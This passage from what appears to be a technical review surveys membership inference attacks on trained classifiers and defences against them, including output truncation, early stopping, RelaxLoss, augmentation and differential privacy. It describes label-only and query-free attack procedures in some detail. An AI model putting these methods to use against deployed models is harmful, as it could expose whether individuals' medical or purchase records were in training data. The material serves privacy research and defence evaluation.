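Tang and colleagues did not test top-k truncation as a defence, but their label-only attacks show how well an attacker could do under its strictest form, where the model returns only the predicted label. These attacks measure how often the model correctly classifies slightly altered copies of a record. Returning only the label would have left test accuracy unchanged and lowered the best attack accuracy by 1.5 points on Purchase100, 1.3 on Texas100 and 4.9 on CIFAR-100. The reductions on Purchase100 and Texas100 are too small to count as protection.

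Hiding the posteriors would not have helped with VGG-16, another image network. The label-only attack on CIFAR-100 was 73.6% accurate against it, compared with 71.1% for the best attack that used posteriors.

The CIFAR-100 figures may be somewhat high for an attacker who sees only labels. One of the two attacks behind them used full access to the model's parameters to find the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, to approximate the best an outsider could do. The other needed only labels, but sent the model 162 shifted and mirrored versions of each image.

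How much the attacker gains from repeated queries depends on the dataset. An attacker who makes one query and sees only a label can use only the correctness rule, whose accuracy follows from the generalisation gap.

| Attack on the undefended model | Purchase100 | Texas100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label (calculated from the gap) | 58.4% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Labels of many altered copies | 65.8% | 64.7% | 69.9% |
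| One full set of posteriors | 67.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

On Texas100, a single predicted label is enough for nearly all of the attack's success above chance, because the model is correct much more often on members than on non-members. On Purchase100, about half of that success requires either posteriors or many queries. Hiding the posteriors and limiting repeated queries might therefore help protect the shopping records, but would do little to protect the hospital records.

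MemGuard, which alters the posteriors but keeps the labels, fits this pattern. On Purchase100 it reduced the best single-query attack's accuracy to 58.7%, almost exactly that of the correctness rule, but the label-only attack still reached 65.8%.

### How much depends on the undefended model

All of these comparisons start from models that leak heavily, and some of that leakage comes from how the researchers trained them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) examined 61 published combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 that reported enough information, 27 used a target model with a generalisation gap above ten points. Most of the targets were also well below the best known test accuracy, which the review lists as 90% for Purchase100, 57% for Texas100 and 96% for CIFAR-100. The undefended models of Tang and colleagues were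 about 7, 5 and 19 points below those figures, respectively.

The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the image model. On Texas100, the undefended model was fairly close to the best known accuracy and still had a gap of 27 points between training and test accuracy. A hospital with only 10,000 records, each with thousands of entries, may be unable to avoid this overfitting.

A small change to a network's design can affect attack accuracy more than a defence does. Tang and colleagues also trained their Texas100 network with a different activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Training accuracy rose from 79.3% to 98.8%, test accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.0%, and attack accuracy rose from 66.0% to 81.7%. On Purchase100, the same change lowered attack accuracy from 67.3% to 63.6%.

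The comparison changes when the starting model is more accurate. Khalil and colleagues' Purchase100 model had a test accuracy of 87.5%, and their reported advantage converts to an attack accuracy of only 56.9%. Some of the difference from Tang and colleagues' 67.3% may come from the attacks, since Khalil and colleagues tried only two simple ones, based on loss and entropy. Early stopping raised test accuracy to 89.6% but lowered attack accuracy only to 55.2%, removing a quarter of the attack's success above chance. A moderate penalty on large weights lowered attack accuracy further, to 52.4%, with a test accuracy of 88.4%.

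## Early stopping: why shorter training leaks less, and where it fails

Early stopping reduces membership leakage because a network usually learns the patterns that many records share before it fits the details of individual records. It works well when a model's accuracy levels off while its leakage is still rising, because the developer can then skip the last part of training and lose little accuracy. If accuracy and leakage rise together, it works badly. Even when early stopping lowers average leakage, it can leave some people exposed, because the records most at risk tend to stand out early in training.

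### From shared patterns to individual records

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss on the training records. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A typical run goes roughly like this:

1. At first the model is unsure about nearly every record. Records of the same class push its parameters in similar directions, and these pushes add up. The model picks up what the class has in common, so its loss falls on members and non-members alike.
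2. The gradient of −log p shrinks as p approaches 1, so typical records soon have little influence. The updates come increasingly from records that the model still gets wrong, such as unusual or mislabelled ones.
3. These records have little in common with others, so the model can lower their loss only by fitting details peculiar to them. That does little for non-members, whose loss stops falling or starts to rise.
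4. If training continues, the model grows more confident even about members it already classifies correctly, because −log p reaches zero only when p is 1. The loss gap between members and non-members keeps widening.

Real training blurs these stages, and different records reach them at different times. Still, when Chen, Cheng and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 network every ten epochs (passes through the training data), the attacks grew steadily stronger along with the generalisation gap, as expected. When the researchers also gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them, the accuracy of the modified entropy rule rose from 82.0% to 87.5%.

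*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) uses LiRA to attack a CIFAR-10 network at six points in its training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who guesses at random would identify 0.1% of members.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points | Members identified at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
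| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

Between checkpoints 4 and 6, the gap hardly changed but the share of members identified more than doubled. The model already classified nearly all members correctly, so most of the change was probably in its confidence.

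Stopping at checkpoint 4 would have lowered test accuracy by 3.6 points and removed about 55% of the leakage above chance. That is close to the trade-off Tang and colleagues measured with average attack accuracy. However, LiRA still identified 83 times as many members as random guessing would. Reducing the attack almost to chance required going back to checkpoint 2, which lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points.

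Attackers can also exploit a model's tendency to learn general patterns before it memorises particular records. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes an attack that compares the final model's score for a record with scores for neighbouring records, which can come from an early checkpoint. The attack identified the most members when it used checkpoints from the early epochs. A developer who publishes checkpoints from several stages of training therefore lets outsiders make this comparison.

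### What stability theory promises

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that taking fewer gradient steps limits how much one record can change a model. Suppose that S and S′ are two training sets of n records that differ in a single record. A training algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every example z,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

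where f is the loss and E averages over the randomness of training. Hardt and colleagues proved that the expected difference between training loss and test loss is then at most ε as well.

To find ε, they compared two training runs, one on each set, that make the same random choices and use one record per step. The runs stay identical until they reach the record that differs. At any given step, the chance of picking that record is 1/n. If no gradient is longer than L, a step of size α on that record can move the two models apart by at most 2αL. Under suitable conditions, the other steps cannot increase the distance. Adding up the expected effect over T steps gives

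ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With a constant step size, the bound equals 2L²α × T/n, where T/n is the number of passes through the data, so halving the passes halves the bound. Clipping gradients, as DP-SGD does, also tightens the bound because it lowers L.

The conditions are strict. The loss must be convex, meaning that its surface has no separate valleys, its gradient must change at a rate of at most β, and the step size must be at most 2/β. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, Hardt and colleagues showed that small constant steps give a bound of 2L²/(γn), which does not depend on the number of steps. This theory therefore gives no reason to expect early stopping to help such a model, for example a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

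For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Hardt and colleagues proved a weaker bound. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most c/t at step t, for some constant c, and it grows in proportion to T^(1 − 1/(βc+1))/n. Developers often keep the step size constant for many epochs, and c must be very large to cover such a schedule. The bound then approaches T/n, the number of passes. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing after the first pass.

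Stability is also a weaker guarantee than privacy, because it concerns average losses. A record's loss could always be 0.5 if the record was not in the training data, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability if it was. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but one query would reveal membership. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much one record can change the probability of every possible result.

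### Choosing when to stop

Ordinary early stopping keeps the checkpoint that scores best on a validation set of records held back from training. It is meant to improve accuracy, and it often stops training too late to protect members. In the experiment by Rahmani and colleagues, the last of the six checkpoints had the highest test accuracy and also leaked the most.

The choice of validation metric can also matter. *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (2026) reports a classifier whose validation accuracy was 94.7% after both two and three epochs of fine-tuning. Its validation loss was lower after two epochs, so only a developer monitoring loss would have had a reason to stop there. Stopping after two epochs lowered the attack AUC from 0.580 to 0.565 without reducing validation accuracy, but this removed only 18% of the AUC above chance. Khalil and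 colleagues found that early stopping improved accuracy but removed only a quarter of the attack's success.

Stopping for privacy usually means choosing a checkpoint from before the best validation score. Song and Mittal saved the model after every epoch and picked one with the accuracy they wanted. The following procedure extends that idea to a developer who wants to limit leakage:

1. Decide on the lowest acceptable accuracy. Hold back some records for measuring accuracy and others to serve as non-members in the attack.
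2. Train the target and the shadow models on the same schedule, and save all of them at the same points. The attack is then adapted to each stage of training, and LiRA needs no new shadow models for each checkpoint.
3. At every checkpoint, measure accuracy, attack AUC and TPR at low FPR.
4. Discard the checkpoints with unacceptable accuracy and choose the one that leaks least among the rest.
5. Repeat the attack on members and non-members that played no part in the choice. The lowest of many noisy measurements is likely to be too optimistic.
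6. Release only the chosen checkpoint.

A checkpoint from partway through a long run may leak a different amount from a model that finished a short run, even if both saw the data equally often. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a language model with 140 million parameters for ten epochs. After the first epoch, LiRA had an AUC of 0.573. When they scheduled the training for only one epoch, the AUC was about 0.68. They believe the learning rates, which differed substantially between the runs, explain the gap. A developer who shortens the whole schedule should therefore measure the leakage again.

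### A baseline for purpose-built defences

Song and Mittal compared early stopping with adversarial regularisation on Texas100 and Purchase100. Adversarial regularisation takes much more work, because the developer has to train a simulated attacker alongside the model. If it gives no more protection than early stopping at the same accuracy, the developer may as well train for less time.

In the table below, the last column gives the accuracy of the best of their four threshold rules.

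| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness rule | Best threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, undefended | 99.8% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100, adversarial regularisation | 92.7% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Texas100, undefended | 81.0% | 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Texas100, adversarial regularisation | 56.6% | 46.4% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
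| Texas100, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | 55.7% | 59.5% |

On Purchase100, the two defended models have almost identical results in every column. Adversarial regularisation may therefore have protected members mainly by keeping the model from fitting its training data fully, which early stopping does without adversarial training. On Texas100, adversarial regularisation gave slightly more protection than early stopping but also lowered accuracy slightly more.

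On Purchase100, early stopping mainly reduced the leakage from the model's greater confidence about members, which made the best rule much less accurate. The generalisation gap fell only from 18.9 to 16.5 points, so the correctness rule stayed almost as accurate as before. On Texas100, the gap fell from 28.7 to 11.4 points, and both rules became much less accurate.

Testing early stopping only against a weaker attack would have overstated its protection. On Texas100, early stopping cut the accuracy of an attack that uses a single confidence threshold for all classes from 64.7% to 55.8%, which removes 61% of the attack's success above chance. When the attack used a separate threshold for each class, early stopping cut its accuracy from 67.8% to 59.4%, which removes only 47%.

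### Training longer without leaking more

Early stopping lowers leakage by giving up whatever the model would have learned later. Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, proposed a way to keep training while holding the training loss above a floor. The developer chooses a target loss α, and the training program checks the average loss of each batch of records:

- If the loss is at or above α, the program takes an ordinary step to reduce it.
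- If the loss is below α in an even-numbered epoch, the program steps in the opposite direction and increases it.
- If the loss is below α in an odd-numbered epoch, the program trains the model to keep its current probability for the correct class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes.

The last rule protects accuracy. Suppose a three-class model gives 0.45 to the correct class, 0.50 to one wrong class and 0.05 to the other, so its prediction is wrong. Spreading the remaining 0.55 evenly over the two wrong classes gives a target of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. A model that matches this target predicts the correct class without becoming more confident in it.

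RelaxLoss narrows the difference between the average losses of members and non-members. It also spreads out members' losses, which makes a low loss a less reliable sign of membership. On a CIFAR-10 network, the AUC of a simple loss threshold fell from 0.84 without the defence to 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.57 with α = 1.

Chen, Yu and Fritz compared their method, RelaxLoss, with early stopping at regular checkpoints, which for CIFAR came every 25 epochs of a 300-epoch run. Early stopping was generally the strongest of the five regularisation methods they tried, which also included dropout and label smoothing. At equal accuracy, RelaxLoss reduced the attack AUC further, by up to 26% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100. DP-SGD also did better than early stopping on images, but with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

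The 46% is a share of the whole AUC, including the 0.5 that represents chance, so a 46% cut from an AUC below about 0.93 would end below chance. Unless the attack on RelaxLoss did worse than chance, the largest advantage over early stopping on CIFAR-100 must therefore have come at an accuracy where early stopping still left members highly exposed.

RelaxLoss also looked much weaker when the attacker trained shadow models with the same defence. Chen, Yu and Fritz chose α so that test accuracy did not fall, and the table gives the highest attack accuracy on those models.

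| Target model | Undefended | RelaxLoss, non-adaptive attack | RelaxLoss, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| Texas100 | 79.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Purchase100 | 65.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% |

The 50.0% for the CIFAR-100 VGG network is especially misleading. That network still had 99.7% training accuracy and 41.4% test accuracy, so the correctness rule alone would be about 79% accurate. The adaptive results are still large improvements for most of the models, although Aerni and colleagues later found that RelaxLoss protects the most exposed records much less than such averages suggest.

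Data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of each image, can also beat early stopping. The model rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it has less opportunity to memorise one. Rahmani and colleagues tested augmentation on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network they used to test early stopping.

| Training | Test accuracy | Members identified at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
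| No augmentation | 76.6% | 19.56% |
| Random mirroring | 72.6% | 4.52% |
| Random cropping | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| All techniques combined | 89.2% | 0.18% |
| Early stopping at checkpoint 2 | 68.3% | 0.16% |

The combined techniques gave nearly the same measured protection as very early stopping, with accuracy 21 points higher. The 0.18% figure may be too low, because LiRA did better against this model when the attacker trained the shadow models without augmentation. Developers of image classifiers still have good reason to use augmentation first and then look for an earlier checkpoint. Networks trained without augmentation leak unusually heavily, so early stopping has more leakage to remove when it is tested on them.

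### When accuracy and leakage rise together

In *Semi-Leak*, the last 30% of training added only four points of accuracy but more than half of the leakage. Early stopping works only when late training adds a lot of leakage and little accuracy, which is not the case for some models.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement, in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, on 216 recorded demonstrations of simple tasks. Their attacker gives the model the image and instruction from one moment of a demonstration and compares the movement it predicts with the recorded one. A close match suggests that the model trained on that moment.

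The attack's AUC was 0.505 before fine-tuning, 0.801 after 1,000 steps and 0.913 after 3,000, and then levelled off at 0.92 to 0.93. The robot completed 60% of its tasks after 1,000 steps and about 70% at later checkpoints. Stopping at 1,000 steps would therefore have lowered task success by about ten percentage points and removed only about 30% of the leakage above chance.

Small datasets probably explain much of this. With 128 samples per step, the first 1,000 steps used nearly 600 samples for each demonstration, so the model had already seen the same moments repeatedly, even if image augmentation varied them. Peng and colleagues instead randomly switched off parts of the fully trained network while it was in use. This lowered the AUC to 0.722 with 67% task success, both better than the results of stopping at 1,000 steps.

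An AUC of 0.80 for single moments may also understate the risk for a whole demonstration, because an attacker can combine evidence from all its moments. Against the fully trained OpenVLA models, averaging the errors over a demonstration raised the AUC from about 0.92 to 1.00.

Developers often train language models on each text only once, so they cannot reduce repetition any further. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repetition with a model of 44 million parameters. One epoch on the full dataset gave LiRA an AUC of 0.620. Two epochs on half of the dataset, which is the same amount of training, gave 0.744, about twice as far above the chance level of 0.5.

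The stability bound for convex models would also double here, since the number of steps is the same and there are half as many records. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because these models do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer who wants to limit leakage should consider how often the model trains on each record as well as how long training lasts.

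In the ten-epoch run, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797, but at the lowest false-positive rates, which matter most to an attacker who needs near certainty, the attack identified fewer members from later checkpoints than from earlier ones. Rahmani and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers, so a developer cannot assume that an earlier checkpoint is safer by every measure.

Training for only one epoch still leaked some membership information. Hayes and colleagues trained models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters for one epoch, and LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Texts that a model saw late in training tended to be more exposed, probably because it had partly forgotten the earlier ones. Stopping a single-epoch run sooner would keep the unused texts out of the training data, but the last texts used before the stop would then probably be more exposed.

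Image generators also leak well before the end of training. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that every attack it tested was weaker at a checkpoint halfway to the one used in its main experiments, but four existing attacks still had AUCs between 0.707 and 0.771 there on CIFAR-10.

### Records that stand out early

Low average leakage can hide records that the model has already memorised. In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed individual images through 400 epochs of training. They trained a set of models, each on a random half of the data, ran LiRA every ten epochs, and measured the attacker's advantage on each image across the models.

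On CIFAR-10, the rate at which images became vulnerable varied during training. At the peak, about 13% of the images that were safe at one checkpoint were highly vulnerable by the next. Images that were hard for the models to learn were the most likely to become vulnerable. One measure of difficulty, the models' uncertainty about an image due to limited knowledge, had a correlation of 0.916 with how fast the image's vulnerability changed.

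Chen, Wang and colleagues then tested how early they could recognise the images that would be vulnerable in the final model. They added up the changes in the attacker's advantage on each image and flagged those with the largest totals. By epoch 150, they had flagged more than 70% of the images that ended up vulnerable.

Stopping at epoch 150 could still have left some of those images less exposed than they were at the end of training. A flag means only that the attacker's advantage had already changed a great deal, and it could have kept growing afterwards. The measurements are also coarse, because the attack used only 20 shadow models. But if the model is already starting to memorise the hardest images by that point, a developer may have to stop much earlier than the average AUC suggests to protect them.

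The training method also affects this timing. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared standard gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that still work well after small changes. Over 160 epochs, at most 2.7% of safe images became highly vulnerable between checkpoints with standard gradient descent, and at most 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimisation. A stopping point that protects members under one training method may therefore come too late, or unnecessarily early, under another.

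## Returning only the top of the prediction vector

Top-k truncation changes only a trained model's output, so a developer can add it without retraining the model or losing accuracy. It gives almost no protection while the output still includes the largest probability. Returning only the label defeats attacks that read the model's confidence from a single answer, but an attacker can recover much of that confidence by querying the model with many altered copies of a record and comparing the labels. The first label-only attacks often used thousands of queries per record and could rarely identify a member with near certainty. Newer ones use far fewer queries and are more reliable, at least on images.

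### What truncation hides

Suppose a ten-class model gives a record the posteriors 0.90, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the first class is the correct one. With k = 3, the service returns only the first three numbers. In the strictest form, it returns only the name of the first class.

| What the attacker can work out | All ten posteriors | k = 3 | k = 1, with its probability | Label only |
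|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the prediction is correct | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | hidden |
| Second most likely class | yes | yes | hidden | hidden |
| Entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.54 | hidden |

The attacker can still estimate the entropy at k = 3 because the posteriors add up to 1. The seven missing posteriors must total 0.03, and none can exceed 0.02, so the estimate will be close. The confidence rule is unaffected because the correct class is among the three returned. Even if it had come fourth, the attacker would know that its posterior was at most 0.02.

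Returning only the label can't change accuracy, because the most likely class stays the same, but users lose the confidence scores. A doctor can't tell whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%, or which diagnosis came second. A hospital can't identify uncertain cases to send to a specialist, or check the model's calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, call the label-only form the argmax defence, and point out that it isn't an option when legitimate users need the scores.

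### The first test

Shokri and colleagues tried several ways of limiting the output of their shopping and hospital models, which both had 100 classes. Test accuracy was 66% on the shopping records and 55% on the hospital records in every row.

| Output | Attack accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All posteriors (undefended) | 92% | 83% |
| Three largest posteriors | 92% | 83% |
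| Largest posterior | 89% | 82% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |
| All posteriors, rounded to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |
| All posteriors, flattened (temperature 20) | 84% | 76% |

Returning only the three largest posteriors (k = 3) did not weaken the attack. Returning only the largest (k = 1) weakened it very little, as in *Semi-Leak*, because a confident model's largest posterior contains most of the information.

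Withholding the probability as well removed 62% of the attack's success above chance on the shopping records and 30% on the hospital records. On the shopping records, the remaining success seems to come from the correctness rule. The attack flagged 99% of members, and 60% of the records it flagged were members, which implies that it also flagged about 66% of non-members, the same as the share of new records that the model classifies correctly.

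The same calculation gives 46% on the hospital records, well below the model's 55% test accuracy, so the attack did not simply follow the correctness rule there. Shokri and colleagues explain that wrong labels also leak information, because the model tends to put misclassified members and misclassified non-members into different wrong classes.

### Recovering confidence from labels

An attacker who sends altered copies of a record can learn more than its label reveals. Three teams independently published attacks based on this idea in 2021. The version by Rahimian and colleagues rebuilds the hidden posteriors. For a record made up of yes-or-no entries, it goes like this:

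1. The attacker makes 100 copies of the record and flips each entry with a small probability, such as 1.5%. In a shopping record with 600 entries, that changes about nine of them.
2. They send the copies to the target model and note the labels.
3. They work out the share of copies that received each label. If 93 of the 100 copies receive the same label, the estimated top posterior is 0.93.
4. They guess "member" if this share is above a threshold. A shadow model shows them how many entries to flip.

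With images, the attacker adds random noise to the pixels instead. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) also tests shifting and rotating images. One attack sends the original and a copy rotated in each direction, which takes three queries. Another sends the original and every copy shifted by a total of d pixels, which takes 4d + 1 queries. A classifier trained on a shadow model then predicts membership from which copies the target model labelled correctly. The changes have to be moderate, because tiny ones rarely alter any label and large ones make the model fail on members and non-members alike.

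A method that needs more queries measures how far an image must move before the model changes its label. The points where the label changes form the model's decision boundary. The attacker starts from another image that the model puts in a different class, then moves along the boundary towards the original, using only labels to find closer and closer points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues guess "member" when the distance is large, and count the distance as zero if the model already misclassifies the original image.

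Logistic regression shows why distance can stand in for confidence. A two-class model of this type has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it gives the positive class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). For a record x on the positive side of the boundary,

distance to the boundary = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = log(p/(1 − p))/‖w‖.

The numerator is the rescaled confidence that LiRA uses. If ‖w‖ is 2, a confidence of 95% corresponds to a distance of 1.47, and 99% to 2.30. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore knows as much as one who sees the probability. The relationship is only approximate for deep networks.

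Training tends to push members away from the decision boundary because it raises the model's confidence in them. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured this on a heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 model. To change the predicted label, they had to move members an average distance of 1.08 and non-members 0.11. The difference was smaller for models trained on more data.

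### How much the labels gave away

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared attacks on models they had deliberately trained on small datasets, as earlier researchers had done. The table gives attack accuracy.

| Dataset | One label (correctness rule) | One full set of posteriors | Labels of altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Purchase100 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
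| Texas100 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The CIFAR-100 figure in the last column comes from measuring distance, and the others come from querying 10,000 noisy copies of each record. Hiding the posteriors gave no protection on Purchase100 against an attacker willing to send that many queries. On Texas100 and Location, it lowered the attacker's score by three or four points. Tang and colleagues later found similarly small reductions on less overfitted models.

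Attackers don't always need 10,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 model, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries, which cost about 25 cents at the time, to match the best attack that used posteriors. Noisy copies worked better than distance when the attacker had fewer than 300 queries, and even with fewer than 100, label-only attacks beat the correctness rule by four points. Li and Zhang's distance attack had an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 after 131 queries, and hardly improved after 2,500.

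Rahimian and colleagues trained their target models with early stopping, so most of these models leaked less to begin with. The table shows how the AUC of their attack grew with the number of copies.

| Dataset | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Full posteriors, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Purchase100 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Texas100 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
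| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

With a hundred copies, the attack recovered nearly all of the leakage on the three datasets with yes-or-no entries, but only about half on the images. The image results probably make the defence look better than it is, because the attack uses only the consistency of the labels, not their correctness. On CIFAR-100 it guessed membership correctly 67% of the time, while the correctness rule reached 76% with one query. On Texas100 the figures were 57% and 65%. An attacker should use both clues, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues did.

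### Which defences held

Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the term *confidence masking* for defences that hide or distort a model's confidence but leave its labels almost unchanged. Top-k truncation, rounding and MemGuard are all examples. None of them can stop a label-only attack, because the attacker ignores the confidence scores they alter. On Purchase100, MemGuard reduced the standard posterior attack to 50% accuracy, but the label-only attack reached 87.4% with or without the defence.

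Anyone who can see the posteriors can also see the predicted label, so a competent attacker should never do worse than the correctness rule. If a posterior attack on a defended model does worse, the researchers have probably failed to adapt the attack to the defence.

In tests on CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 training images, only a strong penalty on large weights and training with differential privacy consistently reduced leakage, including for unusual images. Both defences change the training itself, and both lowered accuracy a lot. Combining differential privacy with a model pretrained on other images gave the best trade-off. Li and Zhang similarly found that their attacks got past most defences unless the regularisation or noise was strong enough to reduce accuracy significantly.

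Rahimian and colleagues tested DP-SGD with noise levels that kept at least 80% of the undefended model's accuracy. It reduced their attack's AUC to between 0.51 and 0.52 on four datasets and to 0.61 on Location. They also tried randomised response, which returns the label the model predicted 75% of the time and a random other label otherwise. This method needs no retraining, but it makes about a quarter of the correct answers wrong, and the AUC on Location was still 0.80.

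Data augmentation was a weaker defence in these tests than in Rahmani and colleagues' later tests with LiRA. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on shifted copies of each image, which raised its test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the attacks based on posteriors and distance. However, the attack that queries the model with shifted copies became stronger, because the model had trained on those copies. Their setup favoured the attacker, since the model trained on every possible shift of every image in each epoch. A developer who relies on augmentation should still test the model against attacks that use the same kinds of alterations.

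### What hiding the posteriors still achieves

Despite these results, a service that returns only labels is harder to attack than one that returns posteriors. LiRA in its usual form needs a confidence value, as do the threshold rules for confidence and entropy. Without one, the attacker has to send more queries or do more preparation, and thousands of nearly identical inputs may attract attention. Limiting queries adds some protection, although Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

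The early label-only attacks were also poor at identifying individual members with confidence. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on a CIFAR-10 model, each at the strictest setting that still found at least 1% of members. Even then, only 71.4% of the records flagged by the most precise attack were members, and that attack used about 6,000 queries per record. Like the simple threshold rules, all five mistake easy non-members for members. Average attack accuracy therefore understated how well the defence worked against an attacker who needs near certainty.

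### Fewer queries per record

OSLO removes much of that advantage with a single query. The attacker first trains several models on similar data that does not include the target's members. They then alter the image in small steps, using some of these models to choose the changes and the others to decide when to stop. They stop when the second group's confidence in the correct class falls below a chosen level, because a model that had never seen the image would then probably misclassify it. The attacker sends the altered image to the target, and if the target still classifies it correctly, they conclude that the original was a member. On the same CIFAR-10 model, 96.2% of the records that OSLO flagged at its strictest useful setting were members.

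*You Only Query Once* describes another attack that uses one specially made input per record. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, found that this attack matched older ones on AUC but identified fewer than 0.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, barely better than guessing.

Their own attack, DHAttack, is similar to the offline form of LiRA but uses distance instead of confidence. The attacker moves an image towards plain white in 30 equal steps and counts how many steps it takes for the label to change. The attacker then repeats the count on 256 shadow models that did not train on the image, fits a normal distribution to the results, and checks whether the target model's count is unusually high. Measuring in one fixed direction avoids the long search for the nearest point on the decision boundary.

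| CIFAR-10 network | Members identified at 0.1% FPR, best older label-only attack | DHAttack | Queries per record, DHAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.34% | 1.56% | 30 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.18% | 2.58% | 50 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.18% | 2.93% | 50 |

The average measures changed much less. On VGG-16, DHAttack had an AUC of 0.719, slightly below the 0.730 of the best older attack. DHAttack also requires substantial set-up. The attacker first uses the target model to label 20,000 images and also has to train 256 models, although skipping the labelling on VGG-16 lowered the share of members identified only to 1.38%.

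DHAttack works less well outside these conditions. On Purchase100 it identified only 0.34% of members, probably because yes-or-no records have no natural equivalent of fading an image to white. All the target models in the table had generalisation gaps above 24 points, but on traffic-sign models with gaps of seven or eight points, DHAttack identified 0.16% and 0.68% of members.

A defence designed for label-only services weakened DHAttack but did not stop it. The service averages the posteriors of many points around the input and returns the most likely class, which makes the attacker's measurement of the decision boundary less accurate. On VGG-16, this lowered the share of members identified from 1.56% to 0.54%. DP-SGD lowered it to 0.20%, but it also reduced test accuracy from 75.6% to 58.1%, and its noise was still too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

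### Attacks that never query the record

A limit on suspicious queries fails completely if the attacker never sends the record to the target. Li and Zhang's transfer attack works this way. The attacker collects similar data, has the target label it, and trains a shadow model on those labels. They then guess "member" if the shadow model's loss on the record is low. The shadow model was not trained on the record, but it copies enough of the target's behaviour that its loss tends to be lower on the target's members. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the correctness rule.

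*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reduces the amount of data the attacker needs. The attacker starts with a set of records about a tenth the size of the target's training set and creates altered versions of them. The attacker then has the target label the versions the copy is least certain about, retrains the copy on those labels, and repeats the process. Afterwards, the attacker can measure boundary distances on the copy for any number of people without querying the target again.

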